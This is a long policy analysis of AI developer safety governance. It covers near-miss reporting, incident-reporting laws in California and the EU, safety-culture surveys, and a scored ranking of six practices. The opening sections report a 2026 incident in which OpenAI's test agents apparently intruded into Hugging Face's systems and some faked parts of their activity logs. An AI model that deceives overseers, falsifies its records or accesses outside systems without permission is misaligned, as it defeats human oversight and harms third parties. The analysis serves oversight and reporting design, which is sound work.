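OpenAI staff had several opportunities to report a near miss before the July attack on Hugging Face. Analysts at the Aviation Safety Reporting System routinely combine reports of the same event, and a similar team at OpenAI might have connected the message channel found in May, the June alert and the outage in early July. The team would still have had to persuade someone to stop the tests. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

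California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It exempts these reports from the state's public-records law, which avoids the problem that airports have. But Arnold and Llerena point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that three of the law's four categories of incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury. Laws in New York and Illinois use the same definition.

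The fourth category covers deception and has three conditions: the model must deceive its developer to get around controls or monitoring, it must do so outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, and the event must demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the first two conditions were arguably met and the third was the hardest to satisfy. The outside investigators later found that some agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which strengthens the case for deception but does not settle whether the third condition was met.

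On August 10 a state official told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson added that the law is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That aim is reasonable, but the definition is flawed because, as Arnold and Llerena argue, a company often cannot know whether an event involved deception or increased risk until someone investigates it. One purpose of a report is to start that investigation.

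OpenAI did notify the EU. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the deadline for a first report is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Developers then have to send updates until they resolve the incident, and a final report afterward. These rules cover more kinds of harm than California's, but near misses can still fall outside them.

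Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate, and that three researchers spent six days on its premises. Neither set of rules required this outside investigation. Mission Local reports that it was limited to June 26 through July 13. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how extensive its security failures were, or how well it had investigated and fixed them.

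Those limits excluded much of what a near-miss system is meant to uncover. The investigation produced the best public account of what the agents did, but it could not establish why the warning in May had so little effect. OpenAI explained some of this, but outsiders have to rely on the company's own account. Mission Local also cites a Reuters report linking OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed.

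METR has since called for more thorough investigations. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to establish which safeguards were active, whether agents colluded or deceived anyone, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behavior. The researchers would also assess whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the causes. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and suggests narrower initial investigations of the basic facts. Other developers need these early findings most, because they may be running similar tests in the meantime.

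### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed changes to the US state laws and the EU rules on September 18, 2026. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* makes seven recommendations, each of which relates to a gap that became visible this year:

| Recommendation | The gap |
|---|---|
| Require developers to report near misses | Most of California's categories apply only after someone has suffered harm |
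| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The July attack happened during a test, mostly with a model OpenAI did not plan to release |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI chose whether to allow an investigation and limited its scope |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | Hugging Face had stopped the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible |
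| Specify which data developers must keep | Some agents faked parts of their activity logs |
| Test safe harbors, which protect companies that report early and candidly | California sued OpenAI after the company disclosed the incident |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out and share the lessons | The EU does not require developers to share lessons routinely with each other |

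The last recommendation matters most because the hospital evidence and the Washington collision both show that people can have the information and still do too little with it. A law that adopted only the first recommendation could produce many reports that nobody reads.

OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting regulators adjust the list of reportable events, since an event that is surprising this year may be routine next year. They would also accept periodic, aggregated reports of less urgent events, which would take developers less work than filing each one separately.

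The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, disagrees with GovAI about mandatory reporting of near misses. Its paper *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published in May, argues that broad legal requirements would overwhelm regulators with minor reports and discourage companies from sharing early warnings voluntarily. The Forum's members have an interest in a narrow law because they would have to comply with it. But aviation partly supports their argument. US law requires aircraft operators to report accidents and certain serious incidents to the NTSB, and leaves most near misses to a voluntary system run by NASA.

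The two positions are compatible if the law covers a short list of serious near misses. The list could include an agent getting into an outside company's computers without permission, even if it does no damage, while an agent's failed attempt to get out of its sandbox would be shared voluntarily. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) treats such choices as separate parts of the design. A government can set different rules for different kinds of incident on who must report, who receives the reports and how severe an event has to be.

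### Sharing between developers

Sharing near-miss reports helps because a rare hazard may appear at one company long before it appears at the others. If each of six developers has an independent 20 percent chance of encountering a new hazard this year, there is a 74 percent chance that at least one of them will.

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information, and the Forum has tested it with Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers vulnerabilities in models, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate them, and dangerous capabilities. It has no separate category for near misses, although a weakness in a sandbox might count as a vulnerability.

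The Forum says shared information led to concrete improvements in the first year, but gives no examples. It has also built a legal framework to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors. A near-miss scheme could use the same framework.

The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organizations that includes Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, published a more ambitious proposal on August 4. Its draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is openly modeled on ASRS. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Hugging Face among the draft's contributors.

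Members would report unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, breaches of confidential information and certain near misses, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). They would warn affected organizations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. They would publish preliminary facts within 30 days where appropriate, and report on their fixes within 90. A company would have to report an event even if its agent treated the outside system as part of a simulation.

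SAFE would also require members to preserve records of what each agent did, including its instructions, tool use and permissions. An Nvidia executive compared these records to an aircraft's flight recorder. They could make up for the fact that an agent may break a rule overnight without anyone watching, whereas a pilot usually knows when she has had a close call.

The draft has no formal safe harbor. Its supporters expect companies to report anyway because cybersecurity firms are used to sharing information about threats. That may be too optimistic, since cybersecurity firms mostly share information about other people's attacks, while a developer reporting to SAFE would be describing its own failure, possibly while a state attorney general was suing it. The FAA's 1975 program, which received few reports, is a reason to take that difference seriously.

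Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a joint body for AI safety standards, which they hoped to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body could receive near-miss reports. But smaller developers might hesitate to describe their mistakes to an organization run by their largest competitors, a conflict of interest that NASA did not have.

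### Scoring the minimum version

In the minimum version, any employee can report a near miss in confidence to a small team outside the research managers' control. The company promises in writing not to punish anyone for an honest mistake they report. The promise doesn't cover deliberate violations or crimes. The team investigates the most serious reports, and the manager responsible for the problem has 30 days to fix it or explain why not. An outside host then removes identifying details and shares the findings with other developers.

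A developer that received 1,000 reports a year and spent three hours on each would need about two full-time analysts. Hiding a company's identity will be harder than hiding a pilot's, because only a handful of companies train frontier models and a technical detail could reveal which one was involved. The host might have to delay some reports or combine several into one.

The analysts should spend most of their time on surprising reports. They should also count the reports that lead to a change and check a few months later whether each change is still in place. If a year of reports leads to no useful changes, the developer should give the team more authority or shut down the reporting system. Staff would also have to believe the promise of protection. That belief depends on their willingness to speak up, which safety-culture surveys try to measure.

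Unlike a company acting alone, a legal mandate could make every developer take part, including those with the most to hide, and give investigators the power to demand records. It could also protect reporters and companies from some penalties, whereas a company can only promise not to punish its own staff.

Legal protection for near-miss reports would need limits. The FAA forgives individuals for inadvertent mistakes, so a law that copied its conditions would protect an engineer who misconfigured a sandbox more readily than a company that deliberately ran a test with fewer safeguards. That seems fair, but the company's lawyers would still have good reason to keep its reports short.

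A mandate would lower the cost score from 5 to 4 because of legal reviews and filing deadlines, and lower reversibility from 4 to 1 because only the legislature could repeal the law. Plausibility of mechanism could rise from 3 to 4 if the law protected reporters and required someone to check the fixes. It could fall to 2 if the law only required companies to file reports, since lawyers might write most of the reports and regulators might not act on them. Evidence would stay at 1.

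These are the scores for the voluntary system:

| Criterion | Score | Range | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 5 | 4–5 | The system needs about two analysts and some legal help, and it does not delay work unless a report reveals a serious problem. |
| Reversibility | 4 | 3–5 | A company can close an internal system within a quarter, but leaving a sharing agreement takes longer, and it cannot take back what it has shared. |
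| Plausibility of mechanism | 3 | 2–4 | Staff at an AI developer have noticed important near misses, but nobody has publicly shown that a confidential report at one developer prevented an accident there or at another. |
| Evidence from other fields | 1 | 1–2 | Hospital studies found changes in procedures but little evidence of less harm, and AI near misses may be harder to notice, so the low score reflects weak results more than missing studies. |

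## Safety-culture surveys

Near-miss reporting depends on employees who are willing to speak up. Employers use safety-culture surveys to ask employees whether they would speak up and whether they think their managers would listen. Researchers have studied these surveys for decades, mostly to find out whether the answers predict accidents. Much less research has examined whether conducting the surveys prevents accidents.

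Despite their name, safety-culture surveys measure safety climate, which is what employees say at one moment about the priority given to safety. Safety culture is the shared habits and beliefs that shape how an organization treats danger, including habits so ordinary that nobody thinks to mention them. A company can have a good climate and a poor culture if its employees believe that a dangerous shortcut is safe. The psychologist Dov Zohar introduced the concept of safety climate in 1980 with a study of 20 Israeli factories. "Safety culture" became a common term after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, when an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency used it to help explain the accident.

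### From answers to a score

Employees usually mark how strongly they agree with each statement on a scale from 1 to 5. A survey at an AI developer might include these three:

- My manager would delay a launch to fix a safety problem.
- I can question a senior researcher's decision without hurting my career.
- People here skip safety checks when a deadline is close.

Agreement with the last statement indicates a safety problem, so the analyst reverses those answers, turning a 4 into a 2. An employee who answers 4, 2 and 4 is scored 4, 2 and 2, an average of 2.7. Hospitals often report the share of favorable answers instead, which would be one in three for this employee.

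Two teams can have the same average score even if the members of one disagree sharply. If everyone on one team answers 3, and half of another team answers 1 while the other half answers 5, both teams average 3. Researchers therefore check how far the members of a group agree before they treat the average as the group's climate. Small changes in results are also weak evidence of a real shift. If 100 people answer each year and the favorable share drops from 80 to 70 percent, the z-score is about 1.6, below the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance.

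A survey prevents an accident only if employees answer honestly, the questions measure something that affects accident risk, management responds to the results, and the response changes what people do. For example, a survey might show that on-call staff hesitate to stop an expensive test without a senior manager's approval. The company could then give them written authority to stop it, but this would help only if they used that authority when an alert came in at night.

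### What the scores predict

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many earlier studies, measured how closely safety climate and injuries are related. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) found a correlation of −0.39 between a work group's safety climate and its accidents and injuries, but only −0.14 for individual employees' ratings. Group scores probably correlate more strongly because individual moods and grudges partly cancel out when answers are combined.

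A correlation of zero would mean no relationship, and −1 would mean a perfect inverse one. If both measures followed a bell curve, a correlation of −0.39 would mean that a group with an above-average climate had fewer injuries than average about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. At −0.14, the figure would be 54 percent. The meta-analysis corrected its correlations for measurement error, so raw scores would probably predict injuries slightly less well.

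*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) examined whether a poor safety climate comes before injuries or after them. An organization's climate had a correlation of −0.24 with later injuries, and injuries had a correlation of −0.29 with later climate, so past injuries predicted climate a little better than climate predicted future injuries. Employees who have just seen a colleague get hurt naturally rate their employer lower, so a low score may partly reflect an accident that everyone already knows about. OpenAI's staff would probably have given lower scores in August 2026 than in June, when a warning would have been useful.

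Beus and colleagues also found stronger correlations when questionnaires included items that did not belong in a measure of safety climate, so some published correlations are too high. The link between climate and later injuries was weaker when researchers counted injuries over longer periods. A yearly survey may therefore go out of date quickly at a company that reorganizes its research every few months. Of the topics in the surveys, employees' perception of management's commitment to safety best predicted injuries.

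Official injury records are also biased. *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, 2008) compared the official records of US construction firms with medical claims. Firms with a poor safety climate had left out 81 percent of the injuries they should have recorded, compared with 47 percent at firms with a good climate. At those rates, a firm with a poor climate and 100 injuries would record 19, while a firm with a good climate and 50 injuries would record about 27, so the second firm would look more dangerous. Studies that use official records may therefore underestimate how well climate predicts injuries.

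Research on nuclear plants is closer to an AI developer's situation. *Exploring the Relationship Between Safety Culture and Safety Performance in U.S. Nuclear Power Operations* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) used survey answers from about 2,900 employees at 63 sites. Sites with better scores tended to do better on other measures, such as unplanned reactor shutdowns. The relationships were clearer for performance around the time of the survey than a year later, which is consistent with staff describing problems they could already see.

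With 63 sites, a correlation has to be about 0.25 or stronger to be statistically significant, and researchers who test 20 unrelated measures should expect one false positive. None of the sites had a major release of radiation, so the study could link scores only to lesser problems. But it is a better guide than the injury studies to how a survey might work in an industry where serious accidents are rare.

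### Raising the score

A survey can predict accidents without helping to prevent them. *Strategies for Improving Patient Safety Culture in Hospitals* (Morello, Lowthian and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 21 studies of 11 such strategies. Only one study was a randomized trial, and 13 compared hospitals before and after they adopted a strategy. The reviewers found some evidence that safety climate improved when senior leaders regularly visited wards to discuss safety, or when individual units ran programs with several parts. They concluded that the strategies seemed sensible but that the evidence for them was limited.

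That review mainly looked at climate, so it mostly leaves open whether patients suffered less harm. *Promoting a Culture of Safety as a Patient Safety Strategy* (Weaver, Lubomski and colleagues, 2013) covered both climate and patient harm. Of the 33 studies reviewed, 29 reported some improvement in culture or in results for patients. But most of the studies only compared the same hospital before and after a program, and the reviewers rated the strength of the evidence as low. Many programs also combined training, ward visits and new procedures, so a fall in infections might have come from the procedures rather than from a change in culture.

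Zohar got a more encouraging result in *Modifying Supervisory Practices to Improve Subunit Safety* (2002). Researchers repeatedly interviewed maintenance workers about recent conversations with their supervisors, then told each supervisor and the supervisor's manager every week how often safety had come up. Supervisors began to talk about safety more often, while those in the control groups did not change. Minor injuries fell, more workers wore earplugs, and safety-climate scores improved.

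This experiment comes closer than the hospital studies to testing the whole process, from employees' answers to fewer injuries. Unlike an ordinary survey, it gave weekly feedback on one specific behavior to the person who could change it, and these differences probably mattered. A yearly report that a department scored 3.8 for "commitment to safety" gives a supervisor much less to act on.

### The blowout at Snorre Alpha

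On November 28, 2004, gas escaped from a well at Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil platform in the North Sea, and rose through the seabed beneath it. More than 200 people were on board, and most left by helicopter. A small crew stayed and pumped heavy drilling mud into the well until the flow stopped. Nobody died, but the gas could have ignited or destabilized the platform. Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority called it one of the most serious incidents in the country's offshore history.

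In *Safety Culture Assessment: A Mission Impossible?* (2009), Norwegian safety researcher Stian Antonsen compared a safety-culture survey that staff on the platform had filled in before the blowout with the findings of the investigation. The survey gave a favorable picture, but the investigators found that people had failed to follow procedures, assessed risks poorly and broken the rules on barriers that keep a well under control, and that managers had not been involved enough. Antonsen doubted that a survey could have predicted the accident, and argued that questionnaires capture attitudes better than they capture how people work.

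Investigators who know that a well blew out will look for failures and usually find some, so they might have been just as critical of a platform that had no accident. Antonsen's comparison also covers only one platform, Snorre Alpha. Cases like this are compatible with the meta-analyses, because even with a correlation of −0.39, more than a third of groups with an above-average safety climate would have more injuries than average.

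A board can't rule out a serious weakness in a team from one favorable survey score. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one team in ten has such a weakness, and that a survey gives a poor result for 60 percent of those teams and 20 percent of the others. A team with a favorable result would still have about a 5 percent chance of having the weakness. The survey would help the board decide which teams to examine first, but a favorable result would be a bad reason to approve a dangerous test.

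### Who stays silent

Suppose 60 percent of a developer's employees reply to a survey and 80 percent of them give favorable answers. If only 40 percent of the silent employees would have done so, the true figure is

0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 40% = 64%.

The reported score is therefore 16 points too high. If the company knows nothing about the employees who did not reply, it can say only that the true score is between 48 and 88 percent. Having more employees would not narrow that range unless a larger share of them replied.

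A 60 percent response rate is not unusually low. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reports that 51 of 92 experts (55 percent) answered a survey about what AI companies should do to be safe. The experts came from AI companies, universities and civil society, and had no obvious reason to fear the questions.

A score can even rise as conditions get worse if fewer critics reply. Say the developer in the example has 1,000 employees, of whom 640 have a favorable view and 360 do not. A year later, only 600 have a favorable view, and the critics are more nervous about replying. If 450 of the 600 reply but only 80 of the 400 critics do, the score rises from 80 to 85 percent. The response rate falls from 60 to 53 percent, which may be the only visible sign of trouble, so the board should see it next to the score.

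Employees of AI companies have unusually large sums at stake. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage and has since removed the policy, according to The Information.

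Anonymity protects employees from being singled out, but those who own shares still have a financial interest in the survey's results. Someone with $2 million in shares would lose $100,000 if a leaked survey cut the price by 5 percent. This interest matters more now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly. Sending the results only to the board gives employees less reason to protect the share price with their answers, but it leaves the public uninformed.

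Fear of dismissal has a similar effect. In January, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had objected to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the remaining staff take a warning from how nearly impossible it is to prove retaliation. They campaign for stronger whistleblower laws, but their point holds whichever account is true. Staff who saw three more safety researchers lose their jobs in October may decide that even an anonymous form is not worth the risk. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) cites those dismissals as a reason not to rely on self-policing.

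A small team also makes it easy to guess who wrote what. Reporting results only for groups of ten or more may not protect a team of eight. If a company reports results for a department of 20 and for a subgroup of 12 within it, anyone can use subtraction to work out how the remaining eight answered. An outside body can keep the raw answers and check for this problem before it releases any results.

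### When the score becomes a target

A manager whose bonus depends on a survey can improve the score by fixing problems or, more quickly, by hinting before the survey that bad results would hurt the team. Managers can also change the measure. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recounts how a test by Silicon Valley Bank's own risk department showed that rising interest rates could hurt the bank. The department then changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank collapsed after selling bonds at a loss caused by rising rates.

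Kroll and colleagues warn more generally against treating culture as a tool that engineers can install like an operating system. In their view, culture affects which actions seem legitimate, such as a junior pilot overriding a senior one, but doesn't perform those actions. Whether the override holds depends on whether the organization has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a disaster. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers repeatedly warned about launching in the cold, but their objections did not stop the launch.

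The paper argues from past disasters and does not test surveys, and all its examples are cases in which warnings failed. But it identifies a question that most surveys leave out, which is what happened the last time an employee raised a concern. Asking this as well is more informative than asking only whether employees feel free to raise one.

The EU's Code of Practice makes surveys more attractive as targets. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to promoting a healthy risk culture. The signs it lists include leaders who set the tone, staff who can challenge decisions, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. Another sign is that anonymous surveys find staff comfortable raising concerns, aware of the channels for doing so and familiar with the company's safety framework.

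This is the closest any of the new rules come to requiring a safety-culture survey. But because a favorable result helps a company show that it complies and an unfavorable one creates evidence against it, the company has a reason to ask easy questions. Regulators could reduce this incentive by giving credit for an independent survey with a high response rate and a documented response to its worst findings, whatever the score.

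### David Robinson's criticism of OpenAI

On October 3, 2026, David Robinson published an essay in The Atlantic headlined "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had spent three and a half years at the company, led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports on 12 major launches.

Robinson mainly objected to iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, finding problems and then strengthening the safeguards. He argued that it makes periodic failures inevitable and that these failures grow as models become more capable, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. He attributed the practice to a culture of "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise, as quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. He wrote that frontier developers should run more like nuclear plants or busy airports,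 with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. In extracts published by thezvi, he added that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with experience in keeping aircraft safe or preventing reactor meltdowns.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when necessary. Voice of Sikkim reports that he also cited stronger security in test environments, more work with outside evaluators and better real-time monitoring. These are real measures, and some have slowed OpenAI down, but they are mostly safeguards. Robinson was writing about habits, and a company that adds monitors after every incident can still be overconfident.

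Robinson knew the company's safety work well, but he is one former employee, and people who resign in protest are likely to be more critical than those who stay. He acknowledged using a public relations firm but said the decision to speak was his own. Joshua Achiam, who overlapped with him at OpenAI, agreed in a comment quoted by thezvi that AI had not adopted enough safety engineering from other fields.

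A survey could show how many of Robinson's former colleagues share his view, but it might miss the problem he described. Optimistic employees will sincerely report that the company handles risks well, and people who have never worked at a nuclear plant have little to compare it with. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson thought the company moved too fast for him to change its thinking from inside. Optimism would be less likely to distort answers about specific events, so a survey could ask how often in the past three months a deadline had shortened a safety test, or whether the respondent had seen anyone stop a test.

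### Surveys of people who build AI

No frontier AI developer appears to have published a survey of its own safety culture, though some may run one privately. Anthropic has published a survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers about how they use AI at work, so a company can publish what its staff think while keeping its models secret.

Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports that 82 percent of AI workers surveyed said they had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42 percent cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40 percent cited fear of losing equity.

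The question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so someone who kept quiet about an exaggerated sales demonstration would count toward the headline figure on safety. "AI workers" is also a much broader group than employees of frontier developers. The sponsor was Movchan Agency, a British public relations firm, which benefits when journalists repeat a surprising number. In August, Tech.eu's *When AI starts pretending to be your PR team, it's a problem* (2026) reported that the firm had pitched stories to journalists under the names of more than a dozen invented publicists. Its founder blamed ready-made email accounts bought as a temporary fix and promised it would not happen again. PRSA's *PR Firm Used AI-Generated Publicists to Pitch Journalists* (2026) reports that clients did not know about the practice.

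The 82 percent figure is not a usable estimate of how many people stay silent at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The survey's data may still be accurate, and its findings on equity and reputation fit what former employees have described.

AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, has designed a more relevant survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI can take part. The core questions take about five minutes and an optional extension takes another ten. The survey covers employees' concerns, what stops them from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels employees can use. Respondents can skip any question, including the one about where they work. AIWI plans to publish a report but does not intend to compare or rank companies.

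Anonymity makes it hard to know who replied, so AIWI includes small questions that only an insider should be able to answer and looks for contradictory or suspicious responses. AIWI promises on its website that it collects no metadata, but also says there that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. This may be harmless information such as completion times, but a nervous employee might want AIWI to specify it. Open recruitment also tends to attract people with complaints, and AIWI has no fixed list of invited staff from which to calculate a response rate. The results could reveal obstacles that companies should look into, but not how common they are.

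Journalists' interviews have the same limitation. Axios spoke to more than two dozen sources for a November report on unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. Some employees feared that their leaders would put profits before safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us". Interviews with two dozen people can reveal a serious problem, but estimating how many of their colleagues agree requires a survey that invites everyone.

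### Scoring the minimum version

The minimum version is an anonymous survey of all employees, run at least once a year by an outside body that keeps the raw answers and reports directly to the board. Twenty questions would be enough, about half of them on specific recent events. The board gets the response rate, the results for every team large enough to keep its members anonymous, and any written comments once the outside body has removed identifying details. Managers' pay should not depend on the score.

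To avoid the failure Kroll and colleagues describe, the board should decide before it sees the results how it will respond to them. It could promise, for example, that if fewer than 70 percent of a team believe they could stop a dangerous test, someone independent of management will interview the team within 30 days. The interviews matter because people's worries are seldom clear from a low score alone. A team whose response rate suddenly drops should be interviewed in the same way.

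A 15-minute survey would take a company with 3,000 employees 750 hours in total, or about 19 weeks of one person's time. The company would also pay the outside body and spend some time on interviews, but none of this would delay a release unless it uncovered a serious problem.

Developers could check whether the scores predict behavior by running surprise drills in which a team should stop a test, and seeing whether teams with better scores stop it sooner. If the correlation were as strong as the one Christian and colleagues found for injuries, a comparison of about 50 teams would have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Smaller companies could pool their results. If no relationship appeared, boards would have little reason to keep following the score.

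The evidence score starts at 3 because many observational studies have linked safety climate to injuries, and Zohar's experiment reduced minor injuries. It loses a point because worker injuries are very different from AI accidents. The low end of the range is for readers who give little weight to the surveys' ability to predict injuries and want proof that surveying employees improves safety.

| Criterion | Score | Range | Reason |
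|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 5 | 4–5 | A survey takes each employee a few minutes and does not delay work. |
| Reversibility | 5 | 4–5 | A company can stop after any round, although one that has signed the EU's Code may then need other evidence of a healthy risk culture. |
| Plausibility of mechanism | 2 | 2–3 | Employees have strong reasons to stay silent, a favorable survey preceded the Snorre Alpha blowout, and nobody has publicly shown an AI developer acting on a bad result. |
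| Evidence from other fields | 2 | 1–2 | Better scores are linked to fewer injuries, but few studies show that surveys or culture programs reduce harm, and injuries to workers differ from AI accidents. |

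## How the six practices compare

The table below repeats the scores for the minimum version of each practice, with the ranges in parentheses. The audit scores are for an auditor that the developer neither selects nor directly pays. The safety-board scores are for a committee of directors with a veto and its own staff.

| Practice | Cost | Reversibility | Plausibility of mechanism | Evidence from other fields |
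|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety cases | 3 (2–4) | 4 (3–5) | 3 (2–4) | 1 (1–2) |
| Three lines of defense | 3 (2–3) | 3 (2–4) | 3 (2–3) | 1 (1–2) |
| External audits | 4 (3–4) | 3 (2–4) | 4 (3–4) | 2 (2–3) |
| Independent safety board | 4 (3–4) | 3 (2–4) | 3 (2–4) | 1 (1–2) |
| Near-miss reporting | 5 (4–5) | 4 (3–5) | 3 (2–4) | 1 (1–2) |
| Safety-culture surveys | 5 (4–5) | 5 (4–5) | 2 (2–3) | 2 (1–2) |

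No practice scores above 2 for evidence, so the six differ mostly in their scores for cost, reversibility and mechanism.

### Dominance

One practice dominates the other in seven of the 15 possible pairs, compared with about four that chance alone would produce:

- Near-miss reporting dominates safety cases, safety boards and the three lines of defense.
- External audits dominate safety boards and the three lines of defense.
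- Safety cases and safety boards each dominate the three lines of defense.

Nothing dominates audits, near-miss reporting or surveys. Surveys don't dominate anything either, because they have the lowest mechanism score.

Some of these results are fragile. Safety cases dominate the three lines only because they score one point higher on reversibility, where the two ranges overlap. Near-miss reporting dominates safety cases only because it scores better on cost. The scores also leave out the size of each practice's benefit. One safety case that stopped a catastrophic training run would be worth more than years of reports about minor events.

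### Four rankings

Weights are one way to settle the remaining pairs, provided that readers treat the totals as a rough check. With double weight on mechanism, for example, the total for external audits is

(1 × 4) + (1 × 3) + (2 × 4) + (1 × 2) = 17.

The same calculation gives surveys 5 + 5 + 4 + 2 = 16, so audits score higher. The table shows each practice's total and rank in four tests. Totals can be compared only within a column.

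| Practice | Equal weights | Double weight on evidence | Double weight on mechanism | Every score at its low end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-culture surveys | 14 (1st) | 16 (1st) | 16 (joint 2nd) | 11 (1st) |
| External audits | 13 (joint 2nd) | 15 (2nd) | 17 (1st) | 10 (joint 2nd) |
| Near-miss reporting | 13 (joint 2nd) | 14 (3rd) | 16 (joint 2nd) | 10 (joint 2nd) |
| Safety cases | 11 (joint 4th) | 12 (joint 4th) | 14 (joint 4th) | 8 (joint 4th) |
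| Independent safety board | 11 (joint 4th) | 12 (joint 4th) | 14 (joint 4th) | 8 (joint 4th) |
| Three lines of defense | 10 (6th) | 11 (6th) | 13 (6th) | 7 (6th) |

Surveys, audits and near-miss reporting take the top three places in all four tests, and the three lines of defense always come last. Only extreme weights would change this. Safety cases or safety boards would overtake surveys only if mechanism counted more than four times as much as each of the other criteria, with those weighted equally.

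The order of the top three depends on the weights. Audits overtake surveys if mechanism counts more than 1.5 times as much as each other criterion. Many readers would probably weight it that heavily, because surveys get 10 of their 14 points from being cheap and easy to drop. The hypothetical email reminding staff to be careful scored well for the same reasons.

Audits' first place also depends on how the levels are numbered. If the five levels count as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, surveys stay first even when mechanism has double weight. They score 38 points, followed by near-miss reporting with 33 and audits with 30. The top three practices are still the same, as safety cases and safety boards score 21 each and the three lines 17.

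The rank of audits depends even more on who chooses the auditor. An audit by a firm that the developer selects and pays scores 4, 4, 2 and 1. With equal weights its total is 11, level with safety cases and safety boards. With double weight on mechanism its total is 13, and it drops level with the three lines. AI developers currently choose their own evaluators, so none of them has fully adopted the kind of audit that ranks high.

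### How much the ranges matter

Putting every score at its low end is a mild test of the ranking because it lowers all the practices together. At the high end, near-miss reporting leads with 16 points, and safety cases rise to tie with audits and surveys at 15. A reader who scores safety cases high and audits low could easily reverse their order.

To see how likely such a reversal is, suppose that every whole number within a range is equally likely and that the scores vary independently. With equal weights, audits then score higher than safety cases 60 percent of the time, tie with them 18 percent of the time and score lower 22 percent of the time. Surveys score higher than the three lines 98 percent of the time. The order of the top and bottom places is therefore fairly secure, unlike that of third and fourth.

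Real errors would probably not be independent. If AI developers ignored unwelcome findings more often than assumed in the scoring, the mechanism scores for audits, safety boards and near-miss reporting would all be too high.

### What experts thought in 2023

A survey of experts gives a partial outside check. The 51 experts who answered the 2023 survey in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, about half of them from AI companies, rated 50 statements about what the companies should do, from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement. Six of the statements resemble parts of the borrowed practices:

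| Borrowed practice | Statement in the survey | Share who agreed | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| External audits | Commission outside audits of models before release | 98% | 1.80 |
| External audits | Commission outside audits of governance | 86% | 1.34 |
| Near-miss reporting | Report accidents and near misses to governments and other developers | 96% | 1.72 |
| Independent safety board | Have a risk committee within the board | 81% | 1.39 |
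| Three lines of defense | Appoint a chief risk officer | 79% | 1.38 |
| Three lines of defense | Have an internal audit team that reports to the board | 86% | 1.29 |

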